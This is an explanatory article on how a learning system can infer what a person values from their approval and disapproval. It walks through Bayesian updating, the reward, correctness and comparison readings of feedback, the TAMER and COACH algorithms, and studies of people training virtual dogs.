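# Inferring utility from approval and disapproval

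## What approval can reveal about what a person wants

Inferring utility from approval and disapproval means working out what a person wants from how they judge someone else's actions. Suppose Vera watches Otto drive across town. He can take a fast road past a school or a slower one that avoids it. He takes the slower road, and Vera says "good". A computer system records the remark and must estimate what Vera values. She may care about the children, dislike noise, or enjoy a longer ride. Her remark is consistent with all of these, but it fits poorly with a strong preference for short journeys. The system therefore has some evidence, but how much depends on facts about Vera that it may not have, such as whether she noticed the school.

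Vera is the *evaluator*, the person who approves or disapproves. Otto, whose driving she judges, is the *actor*, though the actor could also be a self-driving car's software. The *learner* is the system that uses her judgements to estimate what she wants. If the car's software adjusts its driving to her remarks, it is both actor and learner. A *verdict* is an expression of approval or disapproval of a single action, such as praise, blame, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Whoever the actor is, the learner uses verdicts to infer Vera's wishes, not the actor's. Otto may have driven around the school because he likes the view, but Vera's "good" is not evidence of that.

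What the learner tries to estimate is Vera's *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes she prefers get higher numbers. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn one another's values, describes it as "just an equation" that takes in a person's situation and returns a number for how much they value it. A very simple one for Vera might be

U = −(a × minutes on the road) − (b × risk to the children),

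where a and b are the weights she gives to time and to safety. If the detour takes four minutes longer and lowers the risk by an amount r, her utility is higher for the detour exactly when b × r is greater than 4a. Taken at face value, then, her approval puts a floor under b/a, the weight of safety relative to time: it must exceed 4/r. It sets no ceiling. Vera might accept four extra minutes and balk at ten, or she might accept an hour.

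A utility function only needs to assign higher numbers to the options a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that any other function that preserves the order represents the same preferences equally well. Measuring how much more Vera wants one thing than another requires further evidence, usually about how she ranks gambles. When the numbers are assigned to steps or whole courses of action, AI researchers call the function a *reward function* instead.

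How Vera values an action depends on how she values outcomes and on which outcomes she believes the action may lead to. For this reason, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from choices in games, separates the function that describes how an agent values outcomes from the one that describes how it values actions, given what those actions may lead to. Vera judges an action, the detour, but the learner needs to infer the function that ranks outcomes.

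### Verdicts, choices, comparisons and statements

Otto chose the detour when the fast road was open to him, and that choice reveals something about Otto. By the simplest rule that economists use, a person who picks X from a set that also contains Y regards X as at least as good as Y. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for recovering a reward function from behaviour, builds on the same idea. Vera's approval of the detour is a verdict and reveals something about Vera, so confusing it with Otto's choice would mean attributing his tastes to her.

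In a *comparison*, someone shows Vera recordings of both drives and asks which she prefers, so the learner knows both options. A verdict such as "good" identifies only one option, and because a preference always relates two, the learner has to infer the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two classic attempts to define "good" through preference. On the first, a thing is good if it is better than its absence, so Vera's approval ranks the detour above no detour. On the second, a thing is good if it is better than something neutral, so her approval ranks the detour above whatever would have left her indifferent. A learner that picks the wrong reading will draw a false conclusion even if Vera's "good" was honest.

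A *statement of preference*, such as "I want people to keep away from schools when they drive," covers many drives at once and gives something like a reason, which a verdict on a single drive leaves out.

These kinds of evidence have more in common than the definitions suggest, since giving a verdict also means choosing what to say. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions, praise and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, which the person makes more or less in line with the reward function they have in mind. The learner can then use one method of calculation for all of them, but it often has to guess the options. When Vera picks between two recordings, the options are on the screen, but when she says "good", nobody has written down the alternatives she was weighing. Jeon and colleagues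 warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward function worse.

### Why verdicts are attractive evidence

People can judge performances that they could not give. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare this to sports coaching, where a coach's comments help an athlete whom the coach usually cannot match. Their survey covers work in which Warnell and colleagues used human feedback to train programs to play an Atari bowling game, and the programs ended up playing better than their trainers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the trainers' skill at giving feedback may still limit the result. By contrast, *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that a system that copies people can at best match them, while a system with a good estimate of what they care about could serve those ends better than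 they can.

People can also judge acts they will never be in a position to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people have preferences over things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize they win, and no record of their choices will show these preferences. Vera may not have a driving licence, and she doesn't decide which way Otto turns, but she can say what she thinks of it.

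Even if Vera does drive, her own driving may be a poor guide to how she wants Otto to drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. They first drove a test track. In a later session they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers had disguised. They then rated each style on a scale. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and participants generally wanted the car to drive more defensively than they did.

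Participants did not know their own driving style well. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (0.86), but that belief correlated much less with how they had actually driven (0.40). One participant, riding behind a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The study was small, used a simulator without any sense of motion, and found a statistically significant difference on only two of the four tasks. Other research is mixed. *MAVERIC* (2023), on personalised self-driving cars, cites studies in which people trusted defensive driving more or liked it best, in one case especially if they were aggressive drivers themselves. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites nine publications for the opposite view, that drivers prefer a style like their own. The correlations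 that Basu and colleagues found may explain part of the conflict, because people who want a cautious car and wrongly think themselves cautious will say that they want a car that drives as they do. In any case, a learner cannot assume that Vera's own route past the school shows which route she wants Otto to take, and her approval or disapproval of what Otto does is more direct evidence.

### How a learner uses verdicts

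*Value learning* is the project of building systems that learn what people want from evidence, instead of having programmers specify a goal in advance. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined value learners as agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, so long as their designers provide "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". Approval is one candidate for such evidence. Dewey's agent starts with "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value Learning*.

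Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares the approach with teaching a program to recognise cats. Writing the rule by hand is impossible or nearly so, but a program can learn it from labelled examples. However, the examples may fit several rules, and the program may settle on the wrong one. The two roads in Vera's town differ in danger, but also in length, noise and scenery, and her approval of the detour supports every explanation that favours the slow road. The result also depends on which explanations the learner considers. *Inferring Hidden Motives* describes a utility function with no separate term for altruism, in which concern for other people shows up as a dislike of inequality. If a learner's candidate explanations for Vera's approval include only time and scenery, it will conclude that she likes the scenery, however often she praises Otto for avoiding the school.

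*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for changing the probabilities in the pool. Suppose there are only two candidates, a Vera who wants speed and a Vera who wants safety, and the learner starts with 50% on each. A safety-minded Vera would approve of the detour nine times in ten, and a Vera in a hurry three times in ten. When she approves, the learner multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that verdict, which gives 0.45 for safety and 0.15 for speed. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 75% for safety and 25% for speed. A second approval, if it is independent of the first, raises safety to 90%. The update depends only on the ratio between the two chances of approval, so if both Veras were equally likely to approve, her approval would change nothing. The rule that supplies these chances for each possible utility function is called the *observation model*,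 and most of the assumptions are made in this model.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains an AI model on human judgements of its outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides this kind of training into two parts. First a program learns a reward function from the user's feedback. Then reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, trains a second program to do well by that function. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that the method arose for tasks where a reward function is hard to design. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where people can say which they prefer but there is no correct answer. The feedback is often a comparison and sometimes a verdict, and it can be sparse. In a 2017 system that Zhang and colleagues describe,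 people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and feedback on as little as 1% of the program's actions was enough. Jeon and colleagues note that systems that learn rewards with neural networks commonly compute the single reward function that best fits the judgements, rather than keeping a whole pool of candidates with probabilities.

### The argument from approval to utility

When Vera approves of the detour, the learner concludes that her utility is higher for the detour than for the alternative, an inference that requires six premises.

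1. The verdict compares the act with a *baseline* that the learner can identify. The baseline is the behaviour against which Vera holds Otto's driving. It could be the road past the school, or the way Otto usually drives. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations.
2. The verdict expresses what the evaluator wants. Vera might instead be marking Otto against the rules of the road, and liking a thing, wanting it and approving of it can come apart.
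3. Whether the evaluator voices the verdict does not depend on its content, or the learner knows how it depends. Vera may be someone who praises freely and keeps her complaints to herself.
4. The evaluator understood the act and its effects. Vera knew that there was a school, and that the detour avoided it.
5. The learner did not produce the verdict by influencing the evaluator. If the learner is also driving the car, it has not talked Vera into admiring slow roads.
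6. The verdict is sincere. "Good" is what Vera thinks, and she did not say it to please Otto or to steer his next trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about asking people what they prefer: a wish for privacy or status can shape the answer.

If all six hold and the baseline is the road past the school, then Vera's utility is higher for the detour than for that road. This conclusion depends on the baseline. If Vera was thinking of how Otto drove last week, her approval implies only that she ranks the detour above last week's driving, and we can't infer where she ranks the road past the school.

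The learner will seldom be certain of a premise, and doubt about one usually makes the verdict weaker evidence without making it worthless. Suppose there is an even chance that Vera says "good" whatever Otto does. The chance of approval then rises from 90% to 95% if Vera is safety-minded, and from 30% to 65% if she is in a hurry. After one "good", the learner's probability that she wants safety rises from 50% to about 59%. It would have risen to 75% if Vera always spoke her mind. The third premise matters most over a run of drives, when the learner has to decide how to interpret the trips on which Vera said nothing.

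## Approval as reward, as a mark of correctness, and as a comparison

A learner has to decide what kind of signal Vera's "good" is before it can look for the baseline behind it. Suppose she has two buttons in the car, marked +1 and −1, and presses one after each thing Otto does. Designers of learning systems have interpreted such presses in three ways. On the *reward reading*, a press is an amount of value, and the learner should try to maximise the total. On the *correctness reading*, +1 means the act was right and −1 means it was wrong. On the *comparison reading*, +1 means the act was better than what Otto usually does and −1 means it was worse.

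The choice of reading changes what the learner infers about Vera's utility. For example, there could be a third route across town, a quick ring road that passes no school and that Vera likes best. Otto usually drives past the school, but today he takes the detour, and Vera presses +1. A learner using the comparison reading correctly infers that she prefers the detour to Otto's usual route, while one using the correctness reading wrongly infers that she prefers it to every other route, including the ring road.

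### The three readings as formulas

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of *states*, such as being at a certain junction, and *actions*, such as turning left. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and so describes how an actor behaves. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

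Each r is the expected reward for one step. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

If approval is treated as reward, each r is one of Vera's button presses. The learner adds up the presses it expects from each action, now and later, and takes the action with the highest total.

On the correctness reading, the evaluator has a *target policy* in mind, written π*, and the signal is positive if the action matches it and negative (or zero) if not. The learner doesn't add the signals up. It treats them as clues to the target. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), write this as Bayesian updating, with possible targets in the pool instead of possible utility functions:

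P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(f | s, a, π*) is the chance that an evaluator with target π* gives the signal f for action a.

The comparison reading needs two more quantities. Here the r's inside Q stand for what Vera actually cares about, and Qπ(s, a) is what she can expect if Otto takes action a now and drives as usual afterwards. The *state value* Vπ(s) is the average of these action values, weighted by how often Otto takes each action:

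Vπ(s) = Σ π(s, a) × Qπ(s, a), summed over the actions.

The *advantage* is the difference between them:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s).

Suppose Vera values the school road at 0, the detour at 6 and the ring road at 10. If Otto takes the school road half the time and the detour the other half, V is 3. The advantage is then −3 for the school road, +3 for the detour and +7 for the ring road, which he never takes. The advantages always average zero when weighted by how often Otto takes each road, so an evaluator who followed this formula exactly could not approve of everything an actor does.

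### Why approval is not a payment

If praise were a reward to be maximised, an actor could get more of it by undoing its progress and starting again. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a trainer who wants a pigeon to peck a button and gives it food for every step towards the button. A pigeon that maximises food then has a reason to step away from the button, because it can get more food by stepping towards it again. Computer scientists use the term *positive reward cycle* for a loop that returns the actor to its starting point with a net gain.

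In 2015, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people create these loops when they train an animal. In their garden-path task, a virtual dog on a square grid of nine tiles had to walk from the bottom left corner, up the side and along the top, to a house in the top right corner without stepping on the other four tiles, which were garden. Thirty-nine people each watched all 24 possible steps on the grid and were asked to imagine a different dog each time. They responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) through −0.5 (a scolding), 0 (nothing) and +0.5 (praise) to +1 (treats).

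The researchers then added up each person's responses along one loop that went up twice and right on the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the starting tile. The loop gave a net positive reward for 36 of the 39 participants, and the average was +1.20. Entering the house ended the episode, so a dog that maximized its total reward and looked far enough ahead would never go in. A learner that treated these signals as amounts of utility would conclude that nearly all the participants wanted dogs to walk in circles through the garden, although their instructions were to teach the dogs to stay out of it.

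The participants knew enough to see the problem. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, 35 of 39 said it would. A dog that is praised for four steps of the loop and scolded for two receives that same mixture, worth +1 on the scale, and can then repeat the loop.

Ho and colleagues also sorted the participants by response pattern and found two groups of 17, with five people left over. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the correctness reading predicts. The other rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of the second group had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood the goal. Their praise seems to have meant that a step was allowed, which is weaker than saying it was right. When Ho and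 colleagues regrouped the same data in 2019 with a different similarity measure, the two groups had 15 and 16 members, with eight people in neither. Only one participant in the original analysis gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

People might reward the dog generously at first and less once it has learned, in which case the loop would no longer earn a net reward. To check this, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve for five days, perform perfectly for two, and walk the loop on the eighth. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a net reward. In a longer version in 2019, 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row before the dog walked the loop. The total fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. So people do reduce rewards as a dog learns, but slowly, and they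 were still praising the correct steps along the path at the end.

The 2019 study then had people train programs whose behaviour depended on the feedback they received, in three experiments with 180 people each. Some programs maximised feedback, and others treated it as evidence about a target policy. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to finish the task. The reward-maximising programs went back and forth to collect praise. Their trainers did not respond by giving them less reward than other trainers gave the second kind. The better a program was at maximising reward, the worse people did at training it. The results were much the same when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a virtual dog.

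Reward-maximising programs could learn the task. In simulations, an artificial teacher succeeded with every kind of learner by rewarding arrival at the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. Human teachers did not find this scheme on their own.

The participants may have meant their praise as an incentive and failed to foresee the loops. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning make this mistake. The third set of experiments makes this explanation less likely, because those participants could watch the loops happen and carried on. But a learner doesn't need to settle what the teachers intended, because adding up their approval gives the wrong answer about what they want whether they mean it as a message or are just poor at designing incentives. The experiments have limits: everyone knew that the animals were virtual, the grid was always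 the same, and the dogs had no desires of their own.

Evidence about punishment supports the same conclusion. If punishment were only a negative reward, harmless punishments should have no effect. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if they communicate something. An earlier summary of the same research, *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which calls these punishments "costless", reports that people preferred them to the usual kind in some situations and expected a punishment to teach more when its message was easier to infer. These findings concern what people expect of punishment, which is what matters for interpreting the signals they choose to give. They don't establish that harmless punishment changes behaviour as well as harmful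 punishment does.

However, disapproval may be aimed at the person rather than the act. Mott and Solomon (2025) distinguish punishments aimed at an action from punishments aimed at a person, and found that laypeople think the two send different messages. When recipients mistook one kind for the other, participants based their predictions of the recipients' behavior on what the recipients believed, not on what had actually happened. If Vera scowls because she has decided that Otto is a careless person, a learner would be wrong to count the scowl against today's route.

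Treating approval as a message also lets a learner infer more from each verdict. Ho and colleagues (2017) give the example of a mother who scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which the child could reach a counter with a butcher's knife on it. A child who treats the scolding as a penalty attached to chairs learns only to avoid chairs, but one who treats it as a comment on the value of climbing can ask what the climb would lead to, and may infer that the counter and the knife are bad as well. A learner that wants to know the mother's utility function has to reason in the second way, because she disapproves of an action but her utility concerns an outcome.

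### TAMER and the mark of correctness

The simplest thing approval or disapproval could mean is "right" or "wrong". An influential system called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) comes close to treating feedback this way. Knox and Stone (2008) describe a person watching a program act and giving positive or negative signals. The program learns an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), of the feedback the person would give for each action a in each state s. After each signal h, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the estimate to reduce it. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

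TAMER chooses actions to maximize only the trainer's next signal. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the learner doesn't need to add them up again. Maximizing only the next signal removes the incentive to walk in circles, because the program never gives up praise now to earn more later.

In Tetris, a TAMER program cleared about 66 lines in its third game, when the other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison had cleared at most five. Three of the four other programs, which learned from the game itself and not from a person, eventually surpassed it, clearing thousands of lines or more after 1,500 to 5,000 games.

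Researchers disagree about how to classify TAMER. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) groups it with systems that treat feedback as a reward function. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) says that its feedback should be marks of correctness. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the two readings give the same behaviour when the discount factor is zero. Only the next signal then counts, so the action that earns the most reward is also the one with the best mark.

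A mark of correctness should change only if the evaluator's target changes. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) suspected that human feedback does not behave this way. They called it "a moving target" because trainers would probably raise their standards as a program improved, and they recommended methods that can keep updating their estimate of the feedback. They had not tested this experimentally.

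In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed everyone examples of all three standards. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog performed at its own standard for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route.

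The researchers compared the responses to the first step of the third round, on a scale from −50 to +50.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step, in the same place and with the same goal, received praise after bad behaviour and disapproval otherwise, which a fixed mark of correctness can't explain. The correctness reading is still partly right, because the first step of the alright route was a mistake for a dog that wanted the shortest way, and two of the three groups treated it as one. Even after bad behaviour, the mean rating was well below the median, so the lower-rating half of those participants must have averaged below zero.

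The numbers don't fit the comparison reading exactly either. A dog that usually behaves alright and takes the alright route again should earn about zero, but it earned −18.3, which was significantly below zero. The response after good behaviour should have been the lowest of the three, because that dog had got worse. Instead, it was slightly but not significantly higher than the response after alright behaviour, and only the response after bad behaviour was clearly different from the other two.

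Participants may have combined the two kinds of judgement, and punished a wrong step unless it was a clear improvement. Or they may have compared the dog with what they thought it should have learned by the third round, and been disappointed when an alright dog made the same mistake again after two rounds of feedback. The second explanation would fit the evidence Jeon and colleagues cite that people reward a robot according to their expectations of it. The baseline would then be the behaviour the evaluator expected, which may be better than anything the actor has done so far.

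### COACH and approval that fades

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of human feedback. They illustrate it with an actor that has three possible actions in some state, ordered from worst to best, and already behaves perfectly everywhere else. With Vera's values for the three roads (0, 6 and 10), their case works out as follows.

| What Otto usually does | V | School road | Detour | Ring road |
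|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always takes the school road | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Takes each road equally often | 5.3 | −5.3 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| Nearly always takes the ring road | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The last three columns give the advantage of each road, which is the feedback Vera would give if she followed the formula. While Otto drives past the school, the detour gets +6. Once he has learned to take the ring road, it gets −4. Vera's utility for the detour stays at 6, and the feedback changes only because her point of comparison does.

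Her approval of the ring road also fades from +10 to 0 as Otto takes it more often, although it remains her favourite route. MacGlashan and colleagues call this pattern *diminishing returns* and consider it useful because a trainer can stop giving feedback once the actor has learned. The dog trainers in the 2019 study did reduce their praise, but not to zero. By the end, the dog had walked the path perfectly for seven days, so its steps along the path no longer had any advantage over its usual behaviour, but people still praised them. Ordinary approval therefore seems partly to mean "that was right", even when the action is no better than what the actor usually does.

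COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. In a common family of reinforcement learning methods, called actor-critic methods, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another part (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. That estimate is, on average, equal to the advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the person's feedback in its place. After each action it changes the policy by

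Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and α sets the size of the step. ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change those numbers to make the action more likely. Positive feedback f makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones.

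The researchers compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that had to respond to a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rewards in quick succession to teach the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward.

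TAMER treated the size of the reward as the value of the action. Suppose rapid rewards had given staying still an estimated value of 10, while driving forward stood at 4. A single reward of 1 then pulls the estimate for staying still towards 1, and the robot moves once that estimate falls below 4. But the trainer had praised less because the robot needed less encouragement. A learner estimating Vera's utility would make the same error if it took her fading enthusiasm for the ring road as a sign that she no longer liked it. COACH avoids this problem because any praise makes the action more likely.

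The robot trials were more a demonstration than a fair test, because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used fading praise and the other techniques that COACH supports. They show that the comparison reading can work in practice. The dog experiment is better evidence that ordinary people give feedback of roughly this kind.

### Does COACH work under all three kinds of feedback?

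A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a person will give, so Shah and colleagues asked how COACH performs when the trainer's signal is the immediate reward for a single step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches a target policy, or the advantage.

They found that with immediate rewards and with marks of correctness, COACH settles on a policy that may not be the best one, because it ignores the discount factor γ and behaves as if it were 1. In their example, an actor can turn left for a reward of about 4 followed by one of about 10, or turn right for about 10 at once. Turning left is worth 4 + 10γ and turning right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH favours left whatever γ is, so it chooses wrongly when the trainer's γ is below 0.6.

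The paper contradicts itself on advantage feedback. In one section, Shah and colleagues write that COACH should converge, based on MacGlashan and colleagues' original argument. In the abstract, however, they write that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, and their conclusion is similarly negative. The fault they identify, the missing discount, doesn't depend on the kind of feedback, which supports the more pessimistic claim. But they give no separate example of COACH failing with advantage feedback.

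Their remedy is a variant named E-COACH, for episodic COACH, which multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. Later steps then count for less, as the discount factor requires. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where small changes to the policy bring no immediate improvement although a better policy may exist elsewhere. The proof also assumes a trainer who gives exactly the feedback in the definition, which none of the groups in the dog experiments did.

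One step of their analysis seems to conflict with the garden-path results. According to that step, a learner can treat marks of correctness as rewards, maximise the total, and still arrive at the target policy. An actor that always matches the target earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mistake removes a term from the sum. This reasoning is sound as long as the steps never run out. In the garden-path task, the episode ends when the dog reaches the house, so a dog that does everything right receives only four marks, while one that keeps making mistakes and correcting them can go on receiving more. Adding up marks of correctness is therefore safest in tasks that never end, but most things people approve of, including Otto's drives, do end.

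Even when E-COACH works perfectly, it learns only a policy and keeps no estimate of the evaluator's utility. Otto's car could learn from Vera to take the ring road every time without learning whether she cares about the children, the quiet or the speed. If the school closed, the car would have no basis for predicting whether she would still object to driving past it. TAMER retains a little more because it models what Vera would say about each action, but it doesn't model which outcomes she wants.

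### Working out which reading applies

A learner using the comparison reading has to know what the evaluator thinks the actor usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers can't look inside the learner, so they must estimate its policy by watching it. People seem to do this fairly well. In the eight-day training experiment, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated 0.95 with its true ability, according to the 2019 analysis. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were much less accurate, correlating only 0.44 (the 2015 paper had reported 0.85 for the same experiment). However, these participants had watched every step the dog took. If Vera has ridden with Otto only twice, both times past the school, she will think the school road is his usual route, even if he takes the ring road on all the other days of the year.

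The kind of feedback may also differ from person to person. Zhang and colleagues stress that the success of these algorithms depends on whether people give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes. The kind people give can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. One solution they suggest is for the learner to infer the kind of feedback as it goes along.

A change of verdict is good evidence of which kind of evaluator Vera is. Suppose she praised the detour when Otto was still driving past the school, and criticises it now that he usually takes the ring road. Suppose also that nine times in ten she gives the verdict her rule requires, whichever rule she uses. If she marks acts as right or wrong, one of the two verdicts must be a mistake, and the probability of the pair is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If she compares Otto with his habits, both verdicts follow her rule, and the probability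 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A learner that began with even odds should now put 90% on the comparison reading. It should be less confident if Vera might have changed her mind about the detour, or has only just found out that the ring road exists.

Until the learner has such evidence, it can keep to conclusions that hold on both readings. If Vera approves of the detour because it is the right choice, she ranks it at least as high as any other route, and so at least as high as Otto's usual mixture of routes. If she approves because it beats that mixture, the same conclusion follows directly. Her approval therefore supports the conclusion that the detour is at least as good as Otto's usual mixture on either reading, but it supports the conclusion that the detour is the best available route only if she is marking correctness.

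Disapproval reverses the stronger and weaker conclusions. An act that is worse than usual can't be the best available, and neither can one the evaluator marks as wrong. So if Vera disapproves of the detour, the learner can infer that she would have preferred some other route. It can't infer that she would have preferred Otto's usual route, the school road, because she may think the detour is wrong and the school road is worse.

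The participants who praised a dog for walking the wrong way along the path are an exception to the rule about approval. They approved of a step that was merely allowed, and that would have been worse than usual for a dog that had already learned the task. They made up 16 of the 39 teachers in the 2019 grouping, so a learner that hears Vera say "good" should give real weight to the possibility that the step was merely allowed.

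## Calculating what a verdict says about utility

To use Bayesian updating, a learner needs the probability that each Vera in the pool would approve. It could guess that a safety-minded Vera approves of the detour nine times in ten, or it could calculate this probability from how much she values each road. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for this calculation. They treat praise as a *reward-rational* choice, meaning one that roughly follows a person's reward function.

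### From utility to a chance of approval

When Vera gives a verdict, her options are to approve or to disapprove. Her utility function assigns numbers to drives and not to words, so the learner has to match each option with a drive, a step that Jeon and colleagues call *grounding*. They ground approval in what the actor did and disapproval in what the evaluator expected the actor to do, because people judge relative to their expectations. When Vera says "good", she is in effect choosing Otto's actual drive over the one she expected. The chance that she does so is

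P(approve) = exp(βr(act)) / [exp(βr(act)) + exp(βr(expected act))].

Here r(act) is the reward, or Vera's utility for the course of action, and exp(z) means e to the power z. The *rationality parameter* β sets how closely her verdicts follow her utility. When β is 0, she approves half the time whatever Otto does. As β grows, her verdicts become more reliable, until a single approval proves that she ranks the actual drive at least as high as the expected one. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by imagining a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, and assuming as little else about that person as possible. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

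Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βr(act)) gives a shorter version:

P(approve) = σ(β × [r(act) − r(expected act)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The *logistic function* σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z is 0. The short version shows that only the difference between the two drives matters.

Suppose Otto takes the slow road when Vera expected the fast one. If she values safety, the slow road is worth 2 more to her than the fast road, and if she values speed, it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, she approves with probability σ(2), or 0.88, if she values safety and σ(−1), or 0.27, if she values speed. Starting from even odds, her approval raises the probability that she values safety to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. She disapproves with probability 0.12 if she values safety and 0.73 if she values speed, so her disapproval lowers the probability that she values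 safety to about 0.14.

Disapproval changes the learner's estimate more than approval does in this example. If Vera wants safety, she strongly prefers the slow road and would seldom criticise it. If she wants speed, she only mildly prefers the fast road, so she would still praise the slow one about a quarter of the time.

If Vera expected the slow road, the actual and expected drives are the same, so the difference is zero. Both Veras then approve with probability 0.5, and the learner finds out nothing from either verdict. A learner that doesn't know what she expected can average over the possibilities.

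| What Vera expected | Probability of "safety" after approval | Probability of "safety" after disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| The fast road | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The slow road | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The last row assumes that what Vera expected doesn't depend on what she wants. The results also depend on β. If she expected the fast road, her approval raises the probability of "safety" to 0.54 at β = 0.1 and to more than 0.99 at β = 5.

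The formula is based on the comparison reading of approval, and it fails where people depart from that reading. It implies that when Otto does exactly what Vera expected, she is as likely to criticise him as to praise him, but the people who trained virtual dogs were still praising correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour. The learner cannot adapt the formula to the correctness reading by comparing Otto's drive with the best one available, because even a perfect drive would only equal the best, and its chance of approval would be one half. Adding a constant c inside the brackets of σ to represent how freely Vera praises can fix both problems, but the learner then has to infer c as well.

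### What verdicts cannot identify

Suppose Vera watches hundreds of drivers take the slow road when she expected each of them to take the fast one, and she approves 88% of the time. The learner can infer from this rate that β × [r(slow) − r(fast)] is about 2, but it can't separate the two factors. A careful judge with a mild preference (β = 2 and a difference of 1) approves exactly as often as a careless judge with a strong one (β = 0.5 and a difference of 4), so the learner can't tell them apart however many more drives Vera judges.

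The learner can still compare differences with one another. If Vera approves 98% of the time when drivers detour around a playground, then β times the difference for that detour is about 4, so the playground detour is worth twice as much to her as the school detour, relative to what she expected in each case. This holds for any value of β, provided that β is the same for both detours and that the logistic function is the right link between preference and approval.

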